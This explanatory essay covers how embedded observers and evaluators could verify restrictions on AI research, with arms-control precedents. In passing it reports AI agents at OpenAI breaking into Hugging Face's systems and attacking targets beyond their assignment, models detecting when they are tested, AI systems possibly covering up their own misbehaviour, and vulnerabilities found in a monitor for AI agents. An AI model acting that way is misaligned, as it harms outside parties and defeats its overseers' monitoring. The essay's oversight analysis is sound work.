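# Why embedded observers can check declared AI research but cannot rule out hidden programs

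## What embedded observers check and what they leave open

Verification is how each party to an arms control agreement finds out whether the others are keeping it. Researchers have begun to work out how to verify agreements that restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). One measure they propose is *joint staffing*, in which people from another state or an independent body work inside a laboratory alongside its researchers or watch what those researchers do. An *embedded observer* is anyone stationed there continuously for this purpose, whether the job title is inspector, auditor or evaluator. The *verifier* is the state or body that does the checking.

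Observers matter most where an agreement forbids some research and permits other research that looks much like it. Safety research is the usual candidate for permission, because the restrictions are meant to give it time to advance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of the idea by the law firm Holland & Knight, defines pacing as a slowdown in capability development that lasts until safety research catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability. One possible condition for lifting the halt is a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals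 people intend) with years of solved problems behind it. Under either plan, a ban that included safety research would stop the work that could end the restrictions. A *research exemption* prevents this by permitting safety, defensive or evaluation research that the agreement would otherwise restrict.

The draft treaty shows how such a clause might work. It forbids any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The treaty's technical body may authorize exceptions even above that ceiling, including for safety evaluations, but the United States or China can veto any of them. The body also classifies restricted research topics as prohibited or controlled, and research on controlled topics may continue under monitoring.

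### Why exempt work looks like prohibited work

A team cannot find out whether a model could automate AI research just by asking it a few questions, since some abilities show only after further training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a follow-up to the draft treaty, expects tests for this ability to include fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of examples. But fine-tuning counts as a training run under the treaty's definition. The evaluators use the same chips and much the same code as a team trying to build a stronger model, and both teams may end up with a model that is better at AI research than the one they started with. The runs differ in their purpose and in what happens to the model afterwards, neither of which shows up in a power reading or a satellite picture.

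Biology has had this problem for decades. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the similarity between offensive and defensive work among the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol. Inspectors would have had to learn a great deal about the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets, to tell the two apart.

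An observer in the building can read the experiment plan, ask what the run is for, and come back a month later to see where the model went. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected organizations, including in projects "difficult to distinguish from restricted research". One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Scher notes has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A voluntary version may come sooner. According to Holland & Knight, the first step of Amodei's proposal is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to internal systems, training processes and safety practices.

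### Correctness and completeness

Observers work from a *declaration*, a party's own statement of its sites, chips, staff and projects. An invented laboratory, Alder, illustrates the two ways a declaration can go wrong. Alder declares two projects, both at its headquarters. One tests whether a model usefully helps someone build a biological weapon, and the other studies how to detect when a model is deceiving its users. An embedded observer reads code and sits in on meetings for a year, and finds that both projects are what Alder said they were. The declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it states is true.

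Meanwhile, a third Alder team in another city is training a more capable model in breach of the agreement, using chips bought through a different company. The team's work is a *hidden program*, meaning prohibited work that Alder has kept out of its declaration. Every sentence in the observer's favorable report is still accurate, but the declaration is not *complete* because it leaves out something that Alder had to declare.

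A declaration can also be complete but inaccurate. If Alder had listed the third team but described it as a safety project, the verifier would have known where to send an observer, and one embedded in the second city would have had a fair chance of catching the lie.

### Four claims to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases a framework of four subgoals on this distinction, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The new framework covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

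| Subgoal | Claim the verifier has to check | How Alder could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The party did the declared work as it claims | Alder reports a brief fine-tuning run and in fact trains the model for months |
| 1B | The declared work has the properties the rules require | Alder describes a run truthfully, but the run uses forbidden data or lacks an approval |
| 2A | Known data centers hold no unreported use | Alder's declared chips also run jobs that appear in no declaration |
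| 2B | No hidden data centers exist | Alder's third team works on its own chips in another city |

If all four claims hold, every large use of AI chips is both declared and compliant, so no large violation can exist. A cheat, however, needs only one of the four to fail, and a rational one picks the subgoal where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that the regime as a whole is about as good as its weakest part:

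P(detection) ≈ min(p1A, p1B, p2A, p2B)

Each *p* is the chance that the verifier would catch a violation of the corresponding subgoal. If p2B is the lowest of the four, a second observer at Alder's headquarters may raise p1A and p1B without raising the minimum. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification. A party might spread small violations over several subgoals, or might find that the least detectable violation is too expensive.

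### How far an observer reaches

For 1A, an observer at headquarters has plenty of evidence in the code, the logs, and the researchers' own accounts of their recent work. For 1B, the observer can check approvals and data and help test the finished model. The research exemption depends heavily on the 1B checks, because a party can describe an experiment accurately but mislabel it as safety research, by mistake or on purpose.

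Even at declared organizations, people on site cannot see what a chip is computing, and a large laboratory produces more code than a few auditors can read. Scher informally ranks full-time auditors second among twelve measures for these organizations, behind code review by AI, and concludes that the best monitoring of them would be automated. Testing the model is also difficult, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and the field lacks evaluation methods that are robust to this.

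Embedded observers can only partly check subgoal 2A. Someone in the machine room may notice that the racks draw full power on a weekend when Alder has declared no job. But to rule out unreported use, the verifier must check that the known chips, and the hours they run, add up to the declared work. This is called *compute accounting*, and it requires instruments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that takes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The operator must later be able to show that the declared jobs match that traffic. The proposal addresses 1A and 2A but leaves 2B entirely out of scope, since a recorder on a known cluster, like an observer posted there, cannot detect a cluster the verifier doesn't know about.

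Baker and colleagues divide 2B into two cases. An undeclared cluster may sit inside a known data center, perhaps one hall away from the declared machines, where an observer with full access to the building could well find it. Or it may stand alone somewhere else, like Alder's, where the observer would have no reason to go. The area to search is large. Epoch AI, a research organization that catalogs data centers from public sources, has identified facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, but knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is.

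Some forbidden research could use too little computing power for the framework to cover. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). The draft treaty lets clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside monitored facilities, and Baker and colleagues set their threshold in the thousands. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8. But Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a team that wants to advance the frontier will need more chips to test them, and more chips are easier to detect.

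### One sighting against many clean days

The weakness on 2B arises because it is harder to prove that something is absent than that it is present. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may have to produce a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. Similarly, a party can give a highly credible account of what a particular team does, but will find it very hard to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. If observers spend a year at Alder's headquarters without seeing a prohibited training run, they have shown at most that none took place there, though a single sighting would have proved a violation.

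What those days imply about the other city depends on the *miss rate*, the probability that a measure reports nothing although a violation exists. If the observer never raises a false alarm, a clean report changes the odds as follows:

odds of a hidden program after the report = odds before the report × miss rate

If the declared and hidden sites have nothing in common, the observer will report nothing about the hidden one. The miss rate is then 1, and the odds that a hidden program exists stay the same no matter how many days pass without a report. Those odds fall only if people, chips or results move between the sites in a way the observer might notice.

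The sign of a hidden program that embedded observers are best placed to see is the absence of people from declared work. A senior engineer may disappear for weeks at a time, or stay on the payroll but stop coming in. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that some absences would stand out. But this sign may become less useful, because once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden program needs chips and hardly any staff.

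Harack and colleagues point out that the total amount of computing power is known and finite, so the more of it a party accounts for, the less can remain for undeclared work. A party that makes chips in secret at least partly escapes this accounting. An observer contributes to it only by confirming that the chips on the declared list are present and doing declared work.

A team that makes a discovery on a small secret cluster may want to use it in a large training run, and under the draft treaty inspectors would be watching the largest clusters. If a reviewer there finds a training method that nobody has published or declared, the method is evidence of research somewhere else. Scher considers this check especially valuable but notes that it catches nothing if the party both experiments and trains in secret.

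Verifiers already look for omissions without waiting for such links to appear. Harack and colleagues explain that verifiers start from declarations, because these contain a limited number of concrete claims, and run separate efforts to catch omissions at the same time. Alder's observer helps check declarations, so finding the third team is mostly someone else's job.

### Whom the observer meets

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A covert state project would resemble the Manhattan Project. It would have excellent security and might have its own data centers, and the verifier might not know it exists. A known developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is highly competent at building AI and generally law-abiding. Small rogue groups, made up of academics or others, have few resources and perhaps an ideological motive. Any progress they made would be slow or come from a new approach to AI.

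The known developer is the only one of these that an embedded observer ever meets, because a posting requires an address and a willing host. Scher's catalog of 28 measures likewise includes auditors for declared high-risk organizations but not among the eight measures against covert projects, where whistleblowers and intelligence gathering come first. If a state project recruited from Alder, the observer might notice the departures but would have no hint of where the people had gone. A rogue group with a handful of chips would not cause any departures to notice. Even at the known developer, the observer sees only the declared parts, which in Alder's case leave out the team that matters.

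The known developer is still worth watching because it already has skilled staff and large clusters, so it could break an agreement quickly and with little preparation. An observer makes cheating there risky, so a party set on cheating has to pay for a second site, staff it and keep it secret. The exception that Baker and colleagues allow to their weakest-link rule is relevant here, since the cost of the least visible route may deter a cheat. Whether it does depends largely on the chance of discovery at the second site, and the observer at the first can raise that chance only through the people, chips or results the two sites share.

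## Embedded evaluators and auditors in AI laboratories

The first embedded observers in AI companies arrived in the autumn of 2026, at the companies' invitation. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. They would check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. He regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

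According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could approach employees directly and publish without editorial control. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised that the company would also host evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

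### Disputes over funding and publication

Within days Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should be embedded at a laboratory with which they have other significant business. When NPR questioned Accenture for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the company pointed to two press releases, neither of which mentioned the possible conflict.

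Evaluators who take no fee still depend on their hosts. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests the most advanced models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But according to NPR, METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Hosts also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

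Publication was the hardest issue to negotiate. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Two ideas under discussion were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. The companies' fear is at least partly legitimate, because the details of how a company trains a model can be both its most valuable secret and the evidence an evaluator needs.

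### The agreements of October and November

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest.

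OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the main terms at the two companies:

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
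| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Six people for four months; publishing what employees told them needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
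| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it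 expects the relationships to deepen. Three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise.

thezvi makes a criticism that matters more for a research exemption, namely that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A team there that passed off capability work as safety research would be breaking a rule that nobody on site is assigned to enforce. Apollo did at least obtain the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the deal. It lets a reader distinguish "we looked and found nothing" from "we could not look".

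METR's role at Anthropic comes closest to that of an embedded observer, but it still rests on a voluntary agreement. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, and it includes independent evaluation without specifying how to do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law on frontier AI with five elements, one of which is embedded evaluators.

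### A month on site

Suppose the observer at Alder, the invented laboratory with two declared safety projects and a hidden team in another city, gets everything Amodei described and has a month. The observer spends the first days reading the experiment plans. A useful plan should include the team's research question, the model it starts from, the amount of training it expects to need and what will happen to the model afterwards. Alder's biological weapons project should need examples from biology. If its plan calls for weeks of training on programming and mathematics, an observer who has designed such experiments and knows what they normally require will see a first sign of mislabeling. The observer can also hold the team to its plan. Scher expects compulsory registration of plans mainly to prevent accidental violations, but adds that it makes deliberate ones harder to excuse, since a team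 that bypasses registration has already broken a rule.

The evaluator would next check the code. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. In Alder's second project, on detecting deception, the code should reward the detector for catching lies. An experienced machine learning engineer would notice if it rewarded general problem-solving instead, or if the team had added a new training method that deception research does not need. To recognize the method as new, the engineer has to know what others have published. Anthropic's terms would limit this check, because an improvement may lie in the model's architecture, which METR cannot see.

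In the second and third weeks, the observer compares the training runs with the plans. OpenAI says it gives assessors model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training), source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Checkpoints let the observer test what the model could do on each day of the run. If the fifth checkpoint already answered Alder's question about biological weapons, but the run went on for two more weeks while the model kept getting better at AI research, the team would have to explain why it continued. This testing is slow and requires a specialist in drawing out a model's abilities. If one independent evaluation takes 20 business days, it fills the observer's whole month, so a laboratory of any size needs a team of observers.

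Logs record who started each job and who copied the finished model. They can expose a diversion, for instance if the model from an exempt project is used a week later as the starting point for a commercial one. A security engineer has to read them, and must first check whether they are complete. METR reported on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that month, METR had warned that AI systems could begin to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior. An observer at Alder could therefore be reading an incomplete log even if none of the staff had altered it.

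Meetings and internal messages are the best evidence of a run's purpose. If Alder's deception team spends its weekly meeting celebrating a gain in programming ability and leaves the detector to the last five minutes, that suggests the run is mainly for programming, which the code would not show. The observer needs to be fluent in the team's language and jargon, and to spend enough time in the building that people stop acting differently around them.

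Interviews come last because by then the observer has specific things to ask about, such as why a run planned for two days took nine. If two engineers privately give different explanations, the observer has a lead. METR included private conversations among the conditions it proposed to developers in October. Under the terms that Apollo accepted, OpenAI would first have to approve both engineers, and Apollo could publish what they said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. A company would have little reason to confirm a violation that its staff had revealed, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

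By the end of the month, the observer should have a fairly good idea of whether Alder's two projects match the declaration. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

### What METR learned from OpenAI's records

The best evidence of what outsiders can establish from a laboratory's records is an investigation that METR and Redwood published in August 2026. In July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to examine what the agents had done. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

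Amodei relies on the researchers' report for his claims that the agents behaved as a devoted collective and attacked targets unrelated to their assignment. Nobody could have reconstructed the agents' conduct and apparent aims from the damage at Hugging Face alone. The researchers also flagged gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts on their last visit, according to Reuters. So outsiders who know a subject well can sometimes catch an omission within a set of records. But unlike the observer at Alder, these investigators knew that something had happened and roughly what to look for, because the break-in had a victim outside OpenAI.

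There was far more material than three people could read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood revised its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company, though they maintain that the redactions and edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the worry that a harsh experience might deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident.

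METR has also reviewed companies' claims from outside. It reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report using five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This was more than the public gets, but Anthropic wrote all of it. METR's reviewers of an earlier Anthropic report, from the summer of 2025, had to take many of the company's answers on good faith, and they warned that their methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

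### Company evaluators and treaty observers

That warning points to the main difference between today's evaluators and the observers an agreement between states would need. A company evaluator tests safety claims, such as whether a model tries to escape its controls, for a host that has at least some interest in knowing the answer, so there is only a remote possibility that the developer will game the review. A treaty observer would be sent precisely because a rival state might do so to hide that it was breaking its word.

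Several terms that companies have negotiated would be unworkable under a treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, who know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", as Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters. The other side would put little trust in an observer whom the host had picked. The list of approved interviewees is worse, because Alder would leave off anyone who knew about the third team. Anthropic has good reasons to keep customer data from METR, but a customer could be using Alder's models for forbidden research, and the evidence would be in that customer's conversations.

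Companies would also worry more about trade secrets. They now fear that an evaluator might later take what he or she has learned to a competitor. A Chinese auditor at OpenAI would already be working for the government of a competitor's country, and an American auditor at DeepSeek would raise the same fear in Beijing. The dispute over publication would largely disappear, however, because a treaty observer reports to the verifier and does not need to inform the public.

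### Auditors and automated review

Scher's full-time auditors, supplied by the verification authorities, would be treaty observers of this kind. The resident inspectors at American nuclear plants show that permanent presence is practical, but their task is easier for two reasons. They work for their own country's regulator, which has legal power over the plant. They can also observe much of the plant's daily operation by walking around it, whereas walking through an AI laboratory reveals little about the research because the work is done on computers.

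Scher prefers two automated methods to human auditors. The first is code review by an AI system, which would screen all of an organization's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, for signs of restricted research. The system could be built to give inspectors only its findings, for instance that a certain file implements a novel training algorithm. A human auditor would remember any training method they read, so limiting what inspectors see would partly solve the problem of the rival's employee. The second method is inference monitoring, which would apply classifiers to users' requests and AI models' outputs to catch either users or models working on forbidden research.

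Scher acknowledges weaknesses in both methods. Inspectors would need proof that the review ran every time it should have, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI or built it to sabotage the check. Users, or the models themselves, could disguise research as something permitted. Proving to outsiders that inference monitoring covers everything would also be very difficult. Scher's ranking is an informal judgment that no one has yet tested in a laboratory, and METR's experience with AI analysts in August is a reason to treat it with caution. However, the METR investigators asked AI agents to make sense of a confusing event, which is a somewhat different task from code review, where the reviewer answers a narrower question about each file and can send doubtful cases to a person.

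Human auditors could still confirm that the reviewing AI sees all of the code, plant test violations to measure how many it misses, and investigate the cases it flags. A cheaper option would be to have no auditors and require the laboratory to keep records and hand them over on request. Scher thinks laboratories would accept this more readily but that it would be weaker evidence of compliance. The OpenAI investigation supports his second point, since the researchers got the more complete transcripts only after they had been in the building and complained.

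### Traces of work elsewhere

Observers would plausibly also learn something about work elsewhere, because a hidden program needs skilled people, money and ideas, and the declared laboratory is the most convenient source of all three.

An observer can learn more from staff departures than an outsider can. An intelligence agency might count departures from Alder, but an observer who has worked there for a year knows what each person was good at. Forty resignations after a new law may mean nothing, but the observer should ask why if the only four people who know how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips all leave within two months and their friends become vague about where they went. Internal messages could reveal more, such as an invitation to a meeting of a group that appears on no organization chart, which is another reason the missing Slack access at OpenAI would matter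 under a treaty.

An observer with training in accounting could notice spending that doesn't match the staff or equipment at the lab. For example, Alder might pay 90 researchers when the observer can match only 70 of them to a desk or a piece of work, or its accounts might show expensive networking equipment that never arrived in the machine room. Reconciling the hours that chips run, however, requires separate instruments.

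One sign of a hidden program is a result with no visible source. Research normally involves failed attempts, so if an Alder engineer proposes an unusual training setting that works the first time, with no failures in the logs, the earlier attempts may have taken place somewhere else. A model that keeps improving can be a similar sign, because under an agreement that restricts both chips and research, models should stop improving, and any further gains must come from progress somewhere. Scher warns that the field is poor at predicting a model's abilities from what went into it, so an unexplained gain would justify an investigation but would not by itself prove that a hidden program exists.

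The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov detected secret research from even thinner evidence. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Two years later, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign physics journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. Since they were unlikely to have all lost interest at once, he correctly inferred that the work had become secret because it was leading to a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. An embedded observer has much more evidence than Flyorov had, and may well notice when people stop talking about a subject they used to discuss.

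But Flyorov could not tell from the silence where the work was being done or how far it had got. His inference also depended on there being no good innocent explanation, and an AI agreement would provide one. People who obey a treaty banning a line of research stop publishing and leave their old teams, just as they would if they were continuing the research in secret. Scher guesses, very roughly, that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Nearly all the researchers who went silent would then have really stopped, and an observer who treated each departure as suspicious would mostly be investigating people who had complied.

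A hidden program with its own staff would leave even fewer traces. A state that knows there are observers at Alder can hire from universities or military institutes, pay through another ministry and never send results back to Alder. Doing without Alder's best people and repeating some of their work is a serious drawback, but it leaves the observer no absences, odd invoices or unexplained successes to notice. The indirect signs work best against a state that is cheating in a hurry and needs Alder to do it.

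In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging two of the most successful American and Chinese laboratories, hiring the best researchers from both countries and giving the new laboratory the world's largest stock of computing power. The merger is meant to stop either country from building a better model in secret while sharing an inferior one. A separate program would be much harder to staff, because if nearly every leading researcher worked at the joint laboratory, the absence of a few would be conspicuous. But each country is secure only as long as the joint laboratory is the most advanced in the world, and its staff cannot establish this by looking at their own work, which would be the same whether or not a secret laboratory had a better model.

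Looking for missing researchers will also become a weaker way to detect hidden programs as AI systems take over research, because copies of a capable model do not leave a gap in the declared staff or appear on a payroll. The automated methods might become easier to use, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but they work only on declared chips.

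Even then, a hidden program could leave one trace at Alder. If it uses AI systems as researchers, it needs the weights of a capable model (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and it may get them from Alder. An observer who watches the logs for copies of the weights leaving the building might catch the theft or handover. The observer will find nothing in the logs if the copy left before the agreement took effect, or if the program can use a model that anyone may download.

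## Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Yongbyon

No embedded evaluator has yet spent more than a few months in an AI laboratory, so the evidence on long postings comes from arms control. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk from 1988 to 2001, and international inspectors were continuously present at North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002. Both groups did their assigned jobs. But while the inspectors at Yongbyon confirmed that plutonium production had stopped, North Korea was pursuing another route to a bomb in places they had no right to visit.

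### Telling two missiles apart at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, had assembled the best known of them, the SS-20. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the plant open to assemble the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the US inspection agency's official history, reports that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. A plant that could lawfully ship SS-25s would therefore have been a good place to hide SS-20s.

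The treaty addresses this problem (Reagan Library, 1987). It lets a party build a permitted missile with one stage that looks like a stage of a banned missile, as long as no other stage does. The first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike, so their second stages had to differ. The SS-20's was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07, so an inspector could tell which missile was in a canister by measuring the second stage. The treaty allows continuous monitoring of the exits of any plant that assembles such a missile, and it names Votkinsk as the Soviet one. The United States had no such plant, so Soviet inspectors monitored a working rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987.

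Up to 30 Americans, most of them contractors, lived in a small compound outside the main exit. They could not enter the plant, but they watched the exits around the clock, patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, and measured any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Railcars that carried missiles were to pass through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the second stage. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened. The openings alone would have been a weak check. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year, a single hidden SS-20 would have had a one-in-ten chance of being among the eight opened.

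*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a summary published by Uppsala University, describes inspectors who watched every truck leaving Votkinsk to confirm that none carried an SS-20. The number of inspectors and the length of the posting are correct, and the inspectors did watch trucks, but the missiles left by rail. The summary also omits the SS-25, which was the reason for the inspections. Inspectors had to distinguish the permitted SS-25 from the prohibited SS-20, which looked much the same. A research exemption for AI would likewise require inspectors to distinguish permitted work from prohibited work that looks similar.

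For more than a year and a half, the inspectors worked without CargoScan, relying on their eyes, measuring tapes and the occasional opening. When the machine was ready in early 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety and operating procedures. On March 1 they declared a railcar with a missile in it but would not let the Americans X-ray it. The inspectors watched the railcar for more than a week. On March 9 Soviet officials moved it out, after the inspectors had the canister opened, and sent two more railcars through without X-rays. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries flew to Votkinsk, and CargoScan was running by the end of the month. Because the Soviet Union could not get the railcars out unseen, Washington knew exactly which checks it had missed.

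### The rest of the Soviet Union

The inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen an SS-20 in a warehouse a thousand kilometers away, so the treaty relied on other inspections to count existing missiles. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 declared sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The two sides updated their declarations every six months and reported each movement of a missile. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and checked that bases had closed. They could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end.

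These rights applied only to places on the declared lists. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the US inspection agency, said that on-site inspection under the treaty was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". The United States had originally asked for challenge inspections, which either party could demand at short notice at a suspected site. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the idea because they feared that the Soviets might accept and claim the same right. In August 1987 the United States sharply reduced its demands for on-site inspection. Officials argued that the smaller plan would still stop cheating but be less useful to Soviet spies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*.

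That left undeclared sites mostly to national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection. The treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide missiles from them. For at most the first three years, either side could also ask the other to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for road-mobile intercontinental missiles, such as the SS-25, and display the missiles in the open. The host had six hours to comply.

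Satellites were much better at observing bases than at counting missiles in storage. Shortly before the signing, the House Intelligence Committee warned that the United States could not reliably monitor the large stocks of undeployed missiles (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*). A few weeks later, Senator Jesse Helms argued that the 650 SS-20s the Soviet Union had declared were too few and that it might be hiding the rest. No hidden SS-20 force has come to light, though a smaller stock of another banned missile has.

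### Missiles that had already left

Votkinsk had also assembled the SS-23, a shorter-range missile that the treaty banned. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), the Soviet Union transferred 72 of them before the signing, 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and the United States did not find out until 1990. On March 7 of that year, East Germany admitted having its share, while the inspectors at Votkinsk were guarding the railcar.

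Accounts of the discovery differ. Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990) reports that a German newspaper revealed the missiles first and that American satellites then found a launcher and a transporter. A Newsday story in Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) credits an American military mission that drove through East Germany and photographed what it took to be a battalion of SS-23s. The missiles had left before the inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, so the inspectors could not have helped find them.

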